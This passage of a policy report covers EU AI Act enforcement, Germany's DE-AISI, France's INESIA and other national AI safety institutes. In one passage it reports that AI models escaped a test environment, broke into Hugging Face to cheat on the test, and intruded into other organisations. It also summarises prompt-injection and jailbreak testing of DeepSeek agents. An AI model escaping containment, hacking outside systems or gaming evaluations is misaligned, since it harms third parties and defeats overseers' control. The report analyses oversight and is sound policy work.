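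Alder misses the agreed deadline, so the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. Alder has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest if they promise to keep them secret. Alder has a turnover of €2 billion, so it faces a fine of up to €60 million, which it can challenge before the EU's courts. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, but the total can't exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it.

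Lawyers could have handled every step in this case except recognising that four pages were not a serious answer and running the evaluation, both of which needed the skills of an AI safety institute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, notes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties.

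According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that does not answer gets a second request and then risks a fine. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which means that much of this first round of enforcement did not concern the dangers that an AI safety institute studies.

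The Office faced a harder case after two incidents in the summer. During a test at OpenAI, two models escaped from their test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Stan recounts that they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

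Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on a Euronews report.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked for more information about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. The Commission is also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on both subjects on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

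All the enforcement steps reported by late November were requests for information. The testing company Nemko points out, in discussing the first one, that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The exemption for testing before release

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told the press that this puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

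The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as something a company does deliberately, to see how a system performs at its intended task. A court might not accept that an AI agent accidentally breaking into a real company counts as such testing.

The Office has a better argument if a company already sells the model, or a closely related one, in the EU. The provider must then assess that model's risks and keep it secure, and an escape during a test is relevant evidence about both. The notification rule and the Code's risk reports also give the Office some information before a launch. But a company could in principle train a dangerous model and use it only for internal research, and the Office would have little clear authority over it.

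Hungary wants to close this gap. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts would assess a model's risks while a company was still developing and testing it, and could slow or stop the work if they judged it too dangerous.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent outside experts in development and testing. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, replied that governments must take up such ideas because voluntary promises are not enough. Anthropic's conduct gives his view some support. Martino Lena notes that the company withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute before release and, a few days later, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

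FAST would very probably need a new law, since the Commission's present powers concern models on the EU market and Article 2 of the Act expressly excludes development. Most of the laboratories are also in the United States. The EU could make access to its market conditional on laboratories admitting the experts, but a company might then launch elsewhere first. The EU would also have to find people who can evaluate unfinished frontier models, when the Office already struggles to hire people to evaluate finished ones.

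### Complaints that enforcement is too weak or too costly

Many critics think the Office is too small for its current task. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. They have 72. Touzet would concentrate these staff on the few developers with the most capable models and use the new powers early, because the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years".

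An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, goes further. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on the training computation and test results that companies themselves report, so the Office needs the means to check them.

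Martino Lena doubts that better access would be enough, because developers also make judgements that look technical. For example, when OpenAI measured the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted a refusal to perform a dangerous task as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. That is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company might choose differently and publish a lower score for an equally capable model. Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of such decisions and require each company to explain how it made them.

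Others worry about the economic cost of enforcement. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that the US government used a G20 meeting in September 2026 to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. If Washington retaliates with tariffs, European car makers could be hurt by a decision about an American chatbot. Because the Office is part of the Commission, the officials who enforce the AI Act cannot entirely ignore that possibility.

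The more familiar complaint is that the EU's technology rules stifle innovation. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, rejected it in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026). The Commission hopes investors will value stable rules that are the same in every member state, even if they are stricter than elsewhere. Virkkunen adds that the United States is ending up with many of the same safeguards. Neither argument helps much in estimating what the Office's own requests and tests cost a company.

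European businesses are divided on enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". The open letter argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. One reason might be that most developers under the strictest duties are American, while European firms are more often their customers or, like Hugging Face's users, exposed to their accidents.

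Both complaints could prove right if the Office has a small staff. It needs only a few people to send thirty companies a long list of questions, which each company must then spend time answering. Checking the answers takes the Office far more time, and testing a model takes more still. If the Office has only enough staff to send the questions, developers will bear much of the burden of enforcement with little benefit to public safety.

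## National institutes in Germany, France and other member states

France and Germany have each set up an AI safety institute. Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) is the newer one, and Germans are still arguing about what it should do.

Researchers had argued for a German AI security institute for more than a year before the German government acted. Fox and Leicht (2025), of the think tank Kira, wrote in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that Germany could not count on Britain or the United States to share security findings in time. They also thought foreign institutes would hesitate to share anything with a government that had nobody able to assess it. Germany and Italy were then the only signatories of the 2024 Seoul statement outside the international network of institutes.

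Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the problem more urgent. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a notice from CERTAIN, a German research centre on trusted AI. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how a public debate began in Germany about whether attackers could use the model against the financial system.

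On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to found a national AI safety institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes ministers and security agency representatives, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted a body like Britain's that could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

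DE-AISI began as a "virtual" institution, meaning it draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, covers the security of advanced models. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy, covers their safety. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that this core was already working in early August. The government formally announced the institute's start, in Berlin, on 31 August.

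In late October the German government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

### A non-regulatory institute inside two regulators

DE-AISI is a non-regulatory institute, so it can test and advise but cannot give developers orders. Most German proposals would have it write regular reports for all relevant ministries, evaluate frontier models, do the research this requires and contribute to technical standards.

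However, both agencies at the core of DE-AISI have enforcement powers. The BNetzA coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany and supervises AI in product sectors that previously had no regulator, while established authorities keep their own sectors (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial supervisor BaFin, for example, remains responsible for banks. A developer that shows DE-AISI an unreleased model may therefore be showing it to a regulator's staff.

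The BNetzA cannot itself enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but it can ask the European Commission to use its powers when it needs help with its own supervision. Pralle and colleagues warn that a developer may fear that information it gave DE-AISI voluntarily will be used to support such a request. They suggest that DE-AISI give the two agencies only general findings that do not concern any particular developer. That will be difficult as long as the institute consists largely of those agencies' own capacities.

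Wählisch has nearly the opposite worry, that DE-AISI will produce impressive research that nobody acts on. Wählisch therefore argues that Germany should decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the institute must involve the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office.

Both concerns are hard to satisfy fully, because each finding DE-AISI must pass on gives developers another reason to avoid its tests. A reasonable compromise would require the institute to report urgent dangers, such as a model that can break into hospital networks, and keep other confidential findings internal. Developers would then at least know, before agreeing to a test, what kinds of findings the institute would have to report.

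The institute's range of subjects is also unsettled. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, but the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more capacity and more topics. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security findings on to businesses. Pralle and colleagues would let it examine some specialised models, such as genome-trained models that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models may not cover these.

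### Pay, legal form and seat

Wildberger has promised world-class experts, but ordinary German public-sector pay may not attract them. A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, generally prevents federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest a GmbH (limited company) wholly owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to exceed the pay limit when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over 30 percent of its annual federal allocation into later years, which would help an institute whose priorities may change within weeks.

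Parliament would have to grant these freedoms, as it did for SPRIND, because the legal form alone would not bring them. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could have similar freedoms. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that a law then settle pay and access to classified material.

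A GmbH would be more flexible but not independent of ministers. As its only shareholder, the government would appoint the director and could give instructions. This would keep the institute accountable, but a minister could also discourage it from publishing an inconvenient result. Wählisch wants the institute to have stable funding and the freedom to publish such results, so that it does not become an extension of industrial policy.

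Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Fox and Leicht had suggested about €60 million a year. Bitkom would release the money in stages, as the institute hired first-rate staff. That would protect taxpayers from funding an institute that couldn't recruit, but good candidates might want secure funding before leaving well-paid jobs.

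Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned to host the institute's permanent seat, and members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland offered help with the rent and has several research institutes in Saarbrücken, including a site of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will have to advise ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters. The institute's remit will matter far more to most German firms than its location.

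### What German firms would get from a narrow or a broad remit

Bitkom wants DE-AISI to study only frontier models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. It names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and mass manipulation as the main subjects. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. It would also keep the institute out of policy on AI competitiveness and data centres, so that politicians could not use it for their own purposes.

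According to Wählisch, researchers at DFKI want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. DFKI researchers have also written a concept for a German institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA security research centre. CERTAIN gives its guiding principle as "not to slow down, but to enable". Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the concept, wants a "roof" that connects the authorities, frontier laboratories, German industry and standards bodies, because he thinks another separate centre would add to the fragmentation.

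Both sides have an interest in the outcome, though this does not make either side's argument wrong. Bitkom has more than 2,300 member companies, mostly German but including nearly all the large international ones, and many would rather not have another public body examine their products. DFKI does the kind of research that a broad institute might fund or commission.

A narrow institute would impose almost no direct costs on German companies, because none of them builds frontier models. The institute would mostly test American models. German firms would benefit mainly through better security, for instance if DE-AISI warned banks and power companies about a new form of attack before criminals could use it. But the institute would offer little help to a company that wanted to know whether an AI tool for sorting job applications treated applicants fairly.

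An institute with a broad remit could help companies that use hiring software and the firms that sell it. This software will come under the AI Act's main high-risk duties in December 2027, and many smaller firms will struggle to work out what a good test looks like. A clear public method could save them money on consultants. But the institute would then be testing products that German companies make, and those companies could lose customers or attract the BNetzA's attention after a bad result. A broad remit therefore brings most of the risk of burdening domestic companies, along with much of the practical help.

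A broader programme would also leave less money for each subject. If the institute divided €75 million equally among Bitkom's four subjects, each would get nearly €19 million a year. Adding the seven that DFKI's researchers propose would reduce that to less than €7 million. An equal split is unrealistic, but some frontier evaluations need expensive specialists and secure computers regardless of what else the institute does. It would be sensible to start with the narrow programme and add a commercial subject only when the institute receives new money for it.

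OpenAI, one of the developers whose models DE-AISI would want to test, supports the creation of a German institute and offers its experience from abroad, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (Lobbyregister, 2026). Supporting an institute in principle is easier than giving it an unreleased model to test.

### France's INESIA

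France announced its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA, in early 2025. It is steered by the general secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

INESIA is a federation of four existing organisations and, as Wählisch notes, not a separate legal entity. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, has expertise in how attackers work. Inria is the national research institute for digital science. The LNE is a measurement laboratory that already tests industrial products, and PEReN is a team of government data specialists who help regulators examine digital platforms. The four organisations contribute their own staff and equipment, so the cost of INESIA is hard to separate from their ordinary budgets.

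This arrangement let France start without first deciding on a legal form and a pay scale, both of which Germany is still debating. The disadvantage is that each member has other work and its own management. If ANSSI's specialists have to deal with a serious attack on a ministry, a model evaluation will probably have to wait.

The French government gave INESIA three subjects: risks to national security, support for applying AI rules, and the performance and reliability of models. The third is closest to ordinary business, since manufacturers usually worry more about a model that makes mistakes than about one that might help a terrorist. In 2025 France also took part in the international network's joint testing of AI agents.

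France therefore ties evaluation to industrial policy more closely than Bitkom would like Germany to do. The directorate that helps steer INESIA is also responsible for helping French companies grow. It can tell the testers what industry needs, but it also has a reason to want French models to do well. This conflict of interest is much like the AI Office's, but it does not show that INESIA has treated any French developer leniently.

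### Supervisory authorities elsewhere in the EU

Most public bodies for AI in other member states do a different job. Under the AI Act, every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority for AI systems. These systems are finished products, such as hiring software, and may contain a general-purpose model that another company built.

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) is the best-known example, and its main task is supervision. Italy gave a similar role to its national cybersecurity agency in a 2025 law. These authorities need technical staff and may test products, but that does not make them AI safety institutes. In September 2026 Wählisch listed the places with bodies comparable to DE-AISI. The list included the EU itself, but France was the only member state on it.

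A Spanish start-up that spends a month answering AESIA's questions therefore does so because of the AI Act, or how Spain enforces it. It would spend that month even if no government in Europe had an AI safety institute.

### Whether national institutes duplicate the AI Office

With the AI Office in Brussels, two national institutes and at least 27 supervisory authorities, overlap seems likely. Wählisch warns of repeated research, competing assessments and confusion over who must respond to a serious threat. But the bodies have different powers over different things:

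| Body | What it may test | Basis for testing | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models | AI Act, Article 92 | No |
| DE-AISI | Advanced models; exact scope undecided | Agreement with the developer, or ordinary public access | Yes, before release |
| INESIA | Advanced models | Agreement with the developer, or ordinary public access | Yes, before release |
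| BNetzA, AESIA and other market surveillance authorities | AI systems on their national markets | AI Act and national law | No |
| EU evaluation capacity, planned for 2027 | AI models, including for cybersecurity | Use by developers or the AI Office | Yes, by choosing another evaluator, unless the AI Office orders the test |

The national institutes have no legal powers, so they do not duplicate the AI Office's. Their purpose also differs, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and is outside the AI Office's mandate. Pralle and colleagues add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market and its capacity to spread widely. A model especially good at attacking the control software of one country's railways could be an emergency for that country without clearly meeting this definition.

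The national institutes' tests can overlap. Suppose a French developer has trained a model that counts as posing systemic risk. INESIA asks to test the model's hacking ability before release, and DE-AISI asks for much the same test a week later. The developer can refuse both, but that may be awkward if it hopes for contracts from the French state. An American developer with less to gain from the French state could refuse more easily, so domestic developers may feel more pressure than their foreign rivals to accept voluntary tests.

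After the release, the AI Office could order its own evaluation of the same ability if the conditions in Article 92 are met. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must send the Office any available external evaluation reports along with its own risk report. A thorough report from INESIA could therefore spare the developer a compulsory test. But the Office does not have to accept the report's conclusions, so the developer could in principle face a similar test three times.

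The reporting duty also complicates the plan to keep DE-AISI's findings away from regulators. If a test by DE-AISI counts as an external evaluation and the developer receives the report, the developer may itself have to send it to the AI Office. Pralle and colleagues' proposed limit on what DE-AISI shares would not prevent this.

A second test is sometimes useful. If a model's true chance of completing a simulated attack is 45 percent, ten attempts will produce between two and seven successes about 95 percent of the time. One institute might report two successes and another seven, even if neither made a mistake. Together they would learn more than either alone, especially if they used the same test and shared the detailed results. Testing a released model twice creates little extra work for the developer, because an institute can use the same paid access as any customer. Testing before release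 creates more, because the developer has to arrange special access and explain the model to each team separately.

The most serious duplication may be in hiring. The AI Office already struggles to recruit. If DE-AISI is allowed to pay more, it may recruit from the same small group of European specialists, and perhaps from the Office itself. That would leave Germany better informed but weaken the only European body that can compel a developer to accept a test.

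### Proposals to divide or pool the work

One way to limit the overlap is to divide the work by purpose. Fox and Leicht would confine a German institute to early warning, advice and research on national security, and leave supervision to the BNetzA. Some overlap would remain, because the AI Office and DE-AISI would both want to know whether a model can break into a power company's network, and they would probably use similar tests.

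*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the AI Office and Britain's institute, sets out four levels for the relationship between the two bodies: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The same levels could apply within the EU, varying by task. DE-AISI and the AI Office could collaborate on test methods, coordinate their requests to developers and communicate urgent warnings, while keeping classified work and enforcement files separate. DE-AISI's core is already in contact with the AI Office and with its French and British counterparts.

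The Commission plans to pool more of the testing by supporting an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity would build on the know-how emerging in member states and must cover cybersecurity. The Commission observes that most leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU. The new capacity would do such tests and give the AI Office a European option when it needs outside evaluators. The Commission also plans to set criteria for the outside evaluators that developers use under the Code of Practice.

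Common criteria could save developers more work than a new laboratory would. If DE-AISI, INESIA and the AI Office accepted one another's tests, a developer could prepare its model once. The planned capacity cannot guarantee this on its own, because the Commission says it will not be a conformity assessment body, meaning one that certifies legal compliance. The AI Office could still demand another test after a good result. Without an agreement on whose results count, the new capacity might become one more organisation asking developers for access.

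ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are due to develop a separate testing platform by the end of 2026. Companies and authorities would use it to test how well AI does defensive work, such as finding flaws in software, without exposing real infrastructure. Participants would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform is thus meant mainly for deployers and is not intended to test whether models comply with the AI Act.

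Pooling would also save public money. If all 27 member states built institutes on the scale that Bitkom proposes for Germany, they would spend about €2 billion a year and still compete for the same specialists. Most smaller states could never staff one properly. Hungary's proposed Frontier AI Safety Team would also put the experts at EU level, but it would have the power to slow or stop a model's development, which goes well beyond pooling the work of the existing institutes.

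National institutes would also have more bargaining power if they worked together. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe. It focuses on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. The paper is about access for use, but access for testing raises a similar problem. An American developer can fairly easily refuse a new institute in Berlin. It would find it harder to refuse a joint request from Germany, France and the Commission, because together they could offer one test recognised across the EU market.

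Governments do not readily share secrets with 26 others, which limits pooling. A test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon may rely on classified knowledge, and its result may expose a weakness in one country's defences. Germany and France could share their general test methods with the rest of the EU and still run the most sensitive tests themselves.

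## How the UK, the US and other governments have built their institutes

Governments outside the EU have mostly built their institutes without a law like the AI Act. None of the seven institutes in the table can order a developer to hand over a model before release. They differ in who hosts them, how much money they have and what their governments expect them to do for the economy.

| Country | Host | Powers and access to models | Budget and staff | Stated economic purpose |
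|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No powers; voluntary agreements with developers | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Protect against AI risks so that the economy can grow with AI |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | No powers; voluntary agreements with developers | $10 million a year | Support American innovation and leadership in AI |
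| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | No powers; cooperation with companies and other institutes | Small team inside the agency | Help businesses adopt AI safely |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | No powers; cooperation with companies | About 30 staff planned at launch | Help Korean companies compete abroad |
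| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | No powers; cooperation and openly available models | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | Make Singapore a trusted place to build and use AI |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | No powers; cooperation and research partnerships | C$50 million over five years | Build the trust that adoption depends on |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | No powers; research partnerships | Work spread across universities and other partners | Support safe AI made in India |

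The budget and staff figures are only roughly comparable. Singapore's sum paid for a research centre that already existed two years before the government made it the national institute, and South Korea's figure of 30 staff was the planned number.

### Britain's institute inside a ministry

The UK's AI Security Institute is legally part of its ministry, so the technology secretary answers for it in Parliament. But it has had more freedom than most of the civil service. It grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and has advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000 a year, which compares well with what the AI Office can offer.

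When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, the government presented better protection against AI risks as a way to "unleash" growth. Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, which works with the interior ministry, and took bias and freedom of speech off the institute's agenda. On the same day his department signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. In July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI that also covered possible investment in data centres.

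One British ministry therefore asks Anthropic and OpenAI for unreleased models to test and also wants their services and investment. This could make the ministry reluctant to publish a bad result, but it could also give the institute some bargaining power, because a company that refuses a test disappoints a possible customer.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute began inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and has not traditionally regulated companies. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

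In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had long been presented as national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This was an odd description of the old institute, whose guidelines and tests were voluntary. President Biden had separately ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025. Like some European critics, Lutnick was blaming an institute for the effects of regulation.

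CAISI kept the old institute's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick added two tasks that matter more for competitiveness: comparing American models with those of rival countries, and defending American companies abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. CAISI is therefore a technical partner of the AI Office and, by its mandate, an opponent of at least some of the rules the Office might enforce.

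CAISI's access to models has since widened. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* it also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a criminal could get by breaking the safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping.

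CAISI's resources have not kept up with these agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million annual budget on the five developers mentioned here, it would have $2 million for each and nothing left for guidelines or foreign models.

The US AI safety agency has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

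Since the government's switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026, the centre's official abbreviation has been CAISSI, but CAISI remains the more familiar one.

The centre's place in government may be changing too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later gave ABC News a slightly different account, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

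Critics fear that officials so close to the president will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an institute can have more influence over a release decision and still be less free to tell the public what it found.

CAISI has already become less open. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. It still publishes guidance. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people carry out a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Its partnership with the American company Scale AI has also produced a first test, DualChem, to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark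 through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore learn something about how the centre thinks models should be tested, but less about how American models perform.

### Proposals for compulsory testing in the United States

CAISI also has a role in the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers outside the talks would have found it hard to prepare for a test without seeing the rules.

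Congress has considered going further. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October under which NIST would write standards for frontier models. Government testers and outside organisations would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said that testing whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons requires national security experts, while an outside laboratory might know more about models that deceive their operators.

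Cantwell had earlier co-sponsored a bill to give NIST's AI centre a statutory basis and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The newer principles would make testing compulsory, and violations might carry civil or criminal penalties. The committee has not yet decided how to enforce them.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that under the bill the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges".

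Neither plan had a published legal text when these reports appeared. If Congress adopted either one, American developers might face something more like the AI Office than the British institute. The new law would create the extra burden, but CAISI would probably get the blame if its staff ran the tests.

### Institutes in Asia and Canada

The other five institutes are smaller and give more attention to businesses that use AI. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an agency that already promoted information technology and cybersecurity. The institute has written guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system and organise red teaming. A Japanese insurer can use them to test a chatbot it has bought, even if the institute never examines the underlying model.

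South Korea links its institute to competitiveness most openly. When the institute opened in November 2024, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would help companies reduce the risks that made it harder for them to compete abroad, rather than regulate them. South Korea has domestic developers, including LG and Naver, so testing could delay them as well as help them sell. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. The science ministry oversees the institute and enforces much of that law, so a Korean developer may worry about where its test results end up, as a German developer might with DE-AISI.

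Singapore has no frontier developer to protect. It designated an existing university centre as its institute in May 2024 and has concentrated on test methods, especially for Asian languages. Even without a domestic model, a small trading country benefits if foreign companies consider it a reliable place to deploy AI.

Canada announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024. Public researchers work on the government's priorities, while the research organisation CIFAR funds independent projects. The institute's budget is C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, less than its American counterpart has. The two institutes have the same initials, so "CAISI" in international documents can mean either one.

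India announced its institute in January 2025 as a "hub and spoke" network, in which universities and other partners work on specific problems, such as detecting fake videos or reducing bias. The IndiaAI Mission, which hosts the institute, also subsidises computing power and supports Indian models, so its officials have an interest in the success of the models whose safety their partners study.

### Whether a promoter can also be a tester

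All seven governments give their institutes some economic purpose. This could undermine the institutes' tests, depending on what each institute must do to serve that purpose.

Two American cases give reason for concern about agencies that both promote and regulate an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split those functions in 1974. In 1996, after a fatal ValuJet crash, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties. In both cases, lawmakers thought that officials who wanted an industry to grow might overlook its dangers.

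The comparison is imperfect because those agencies could license reactors or ground aircraft, while CAISI cannot approve or stop anything. If it is too lenient, the harm comes from misleading or missing information.

An institute can mislead people without falsifying any numbers, because its managers choose which models to test, which dangers to look for and which other models to compare them with. They also decide whether to publish the results, and a press officer chooses the headline. An official who wants domestic companies to do well can influence any of these choices, and outsiders will struggle to prove it.

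Defenders of the combination reply that credible testing is a service to industry. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement and standards, and few people think this makes its measurements untrustworthy. Since August 2026 it has also contributed to the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up innovation with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that outside scrutiny of frontier developers would let people invest in AI and deploy it more confidently, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it doesn't see the tests purely as a burden.

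This reply is persuasive only if buyers believe the tester. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all models are sound. An honest institute passes 95 percent of the sound models and wrongly passes 10 percent of the unsound ones. A buyer who hears that a model passed can then be about 90 percent confident that it is sound:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose the institute wants to help domestic developers and passes 60 percent of their unsound models. The buyer's confidence in a domestic model that passed falls to about 61 percent:

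(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The leniency helps developers of unsound models until buyers notice it. After that, it hurts domestic developers of sound models, because good results are no longer strong evidence that a model is sound. A government that wants its industry to benefit from testing therefore has a selfish reason to keep promoters away from the results. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence.

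### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, is a hard case because the findings were useful and also suited the government's trade interests. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including tests of software engineering and cyber skills. The American models did better overall, and one of them cost on average 35 percent less to use than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

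To test security, the testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks, such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents on the American frontier models. When the testers used a common method of breaking safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

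A company choosing a model for its email would want to know this wherever the model came from. DeepSeek had also released the models' weights, so other laboratories could repeat much of the work. One of the American models also had open weights, which made the comparison fairer than if they had all been closed.

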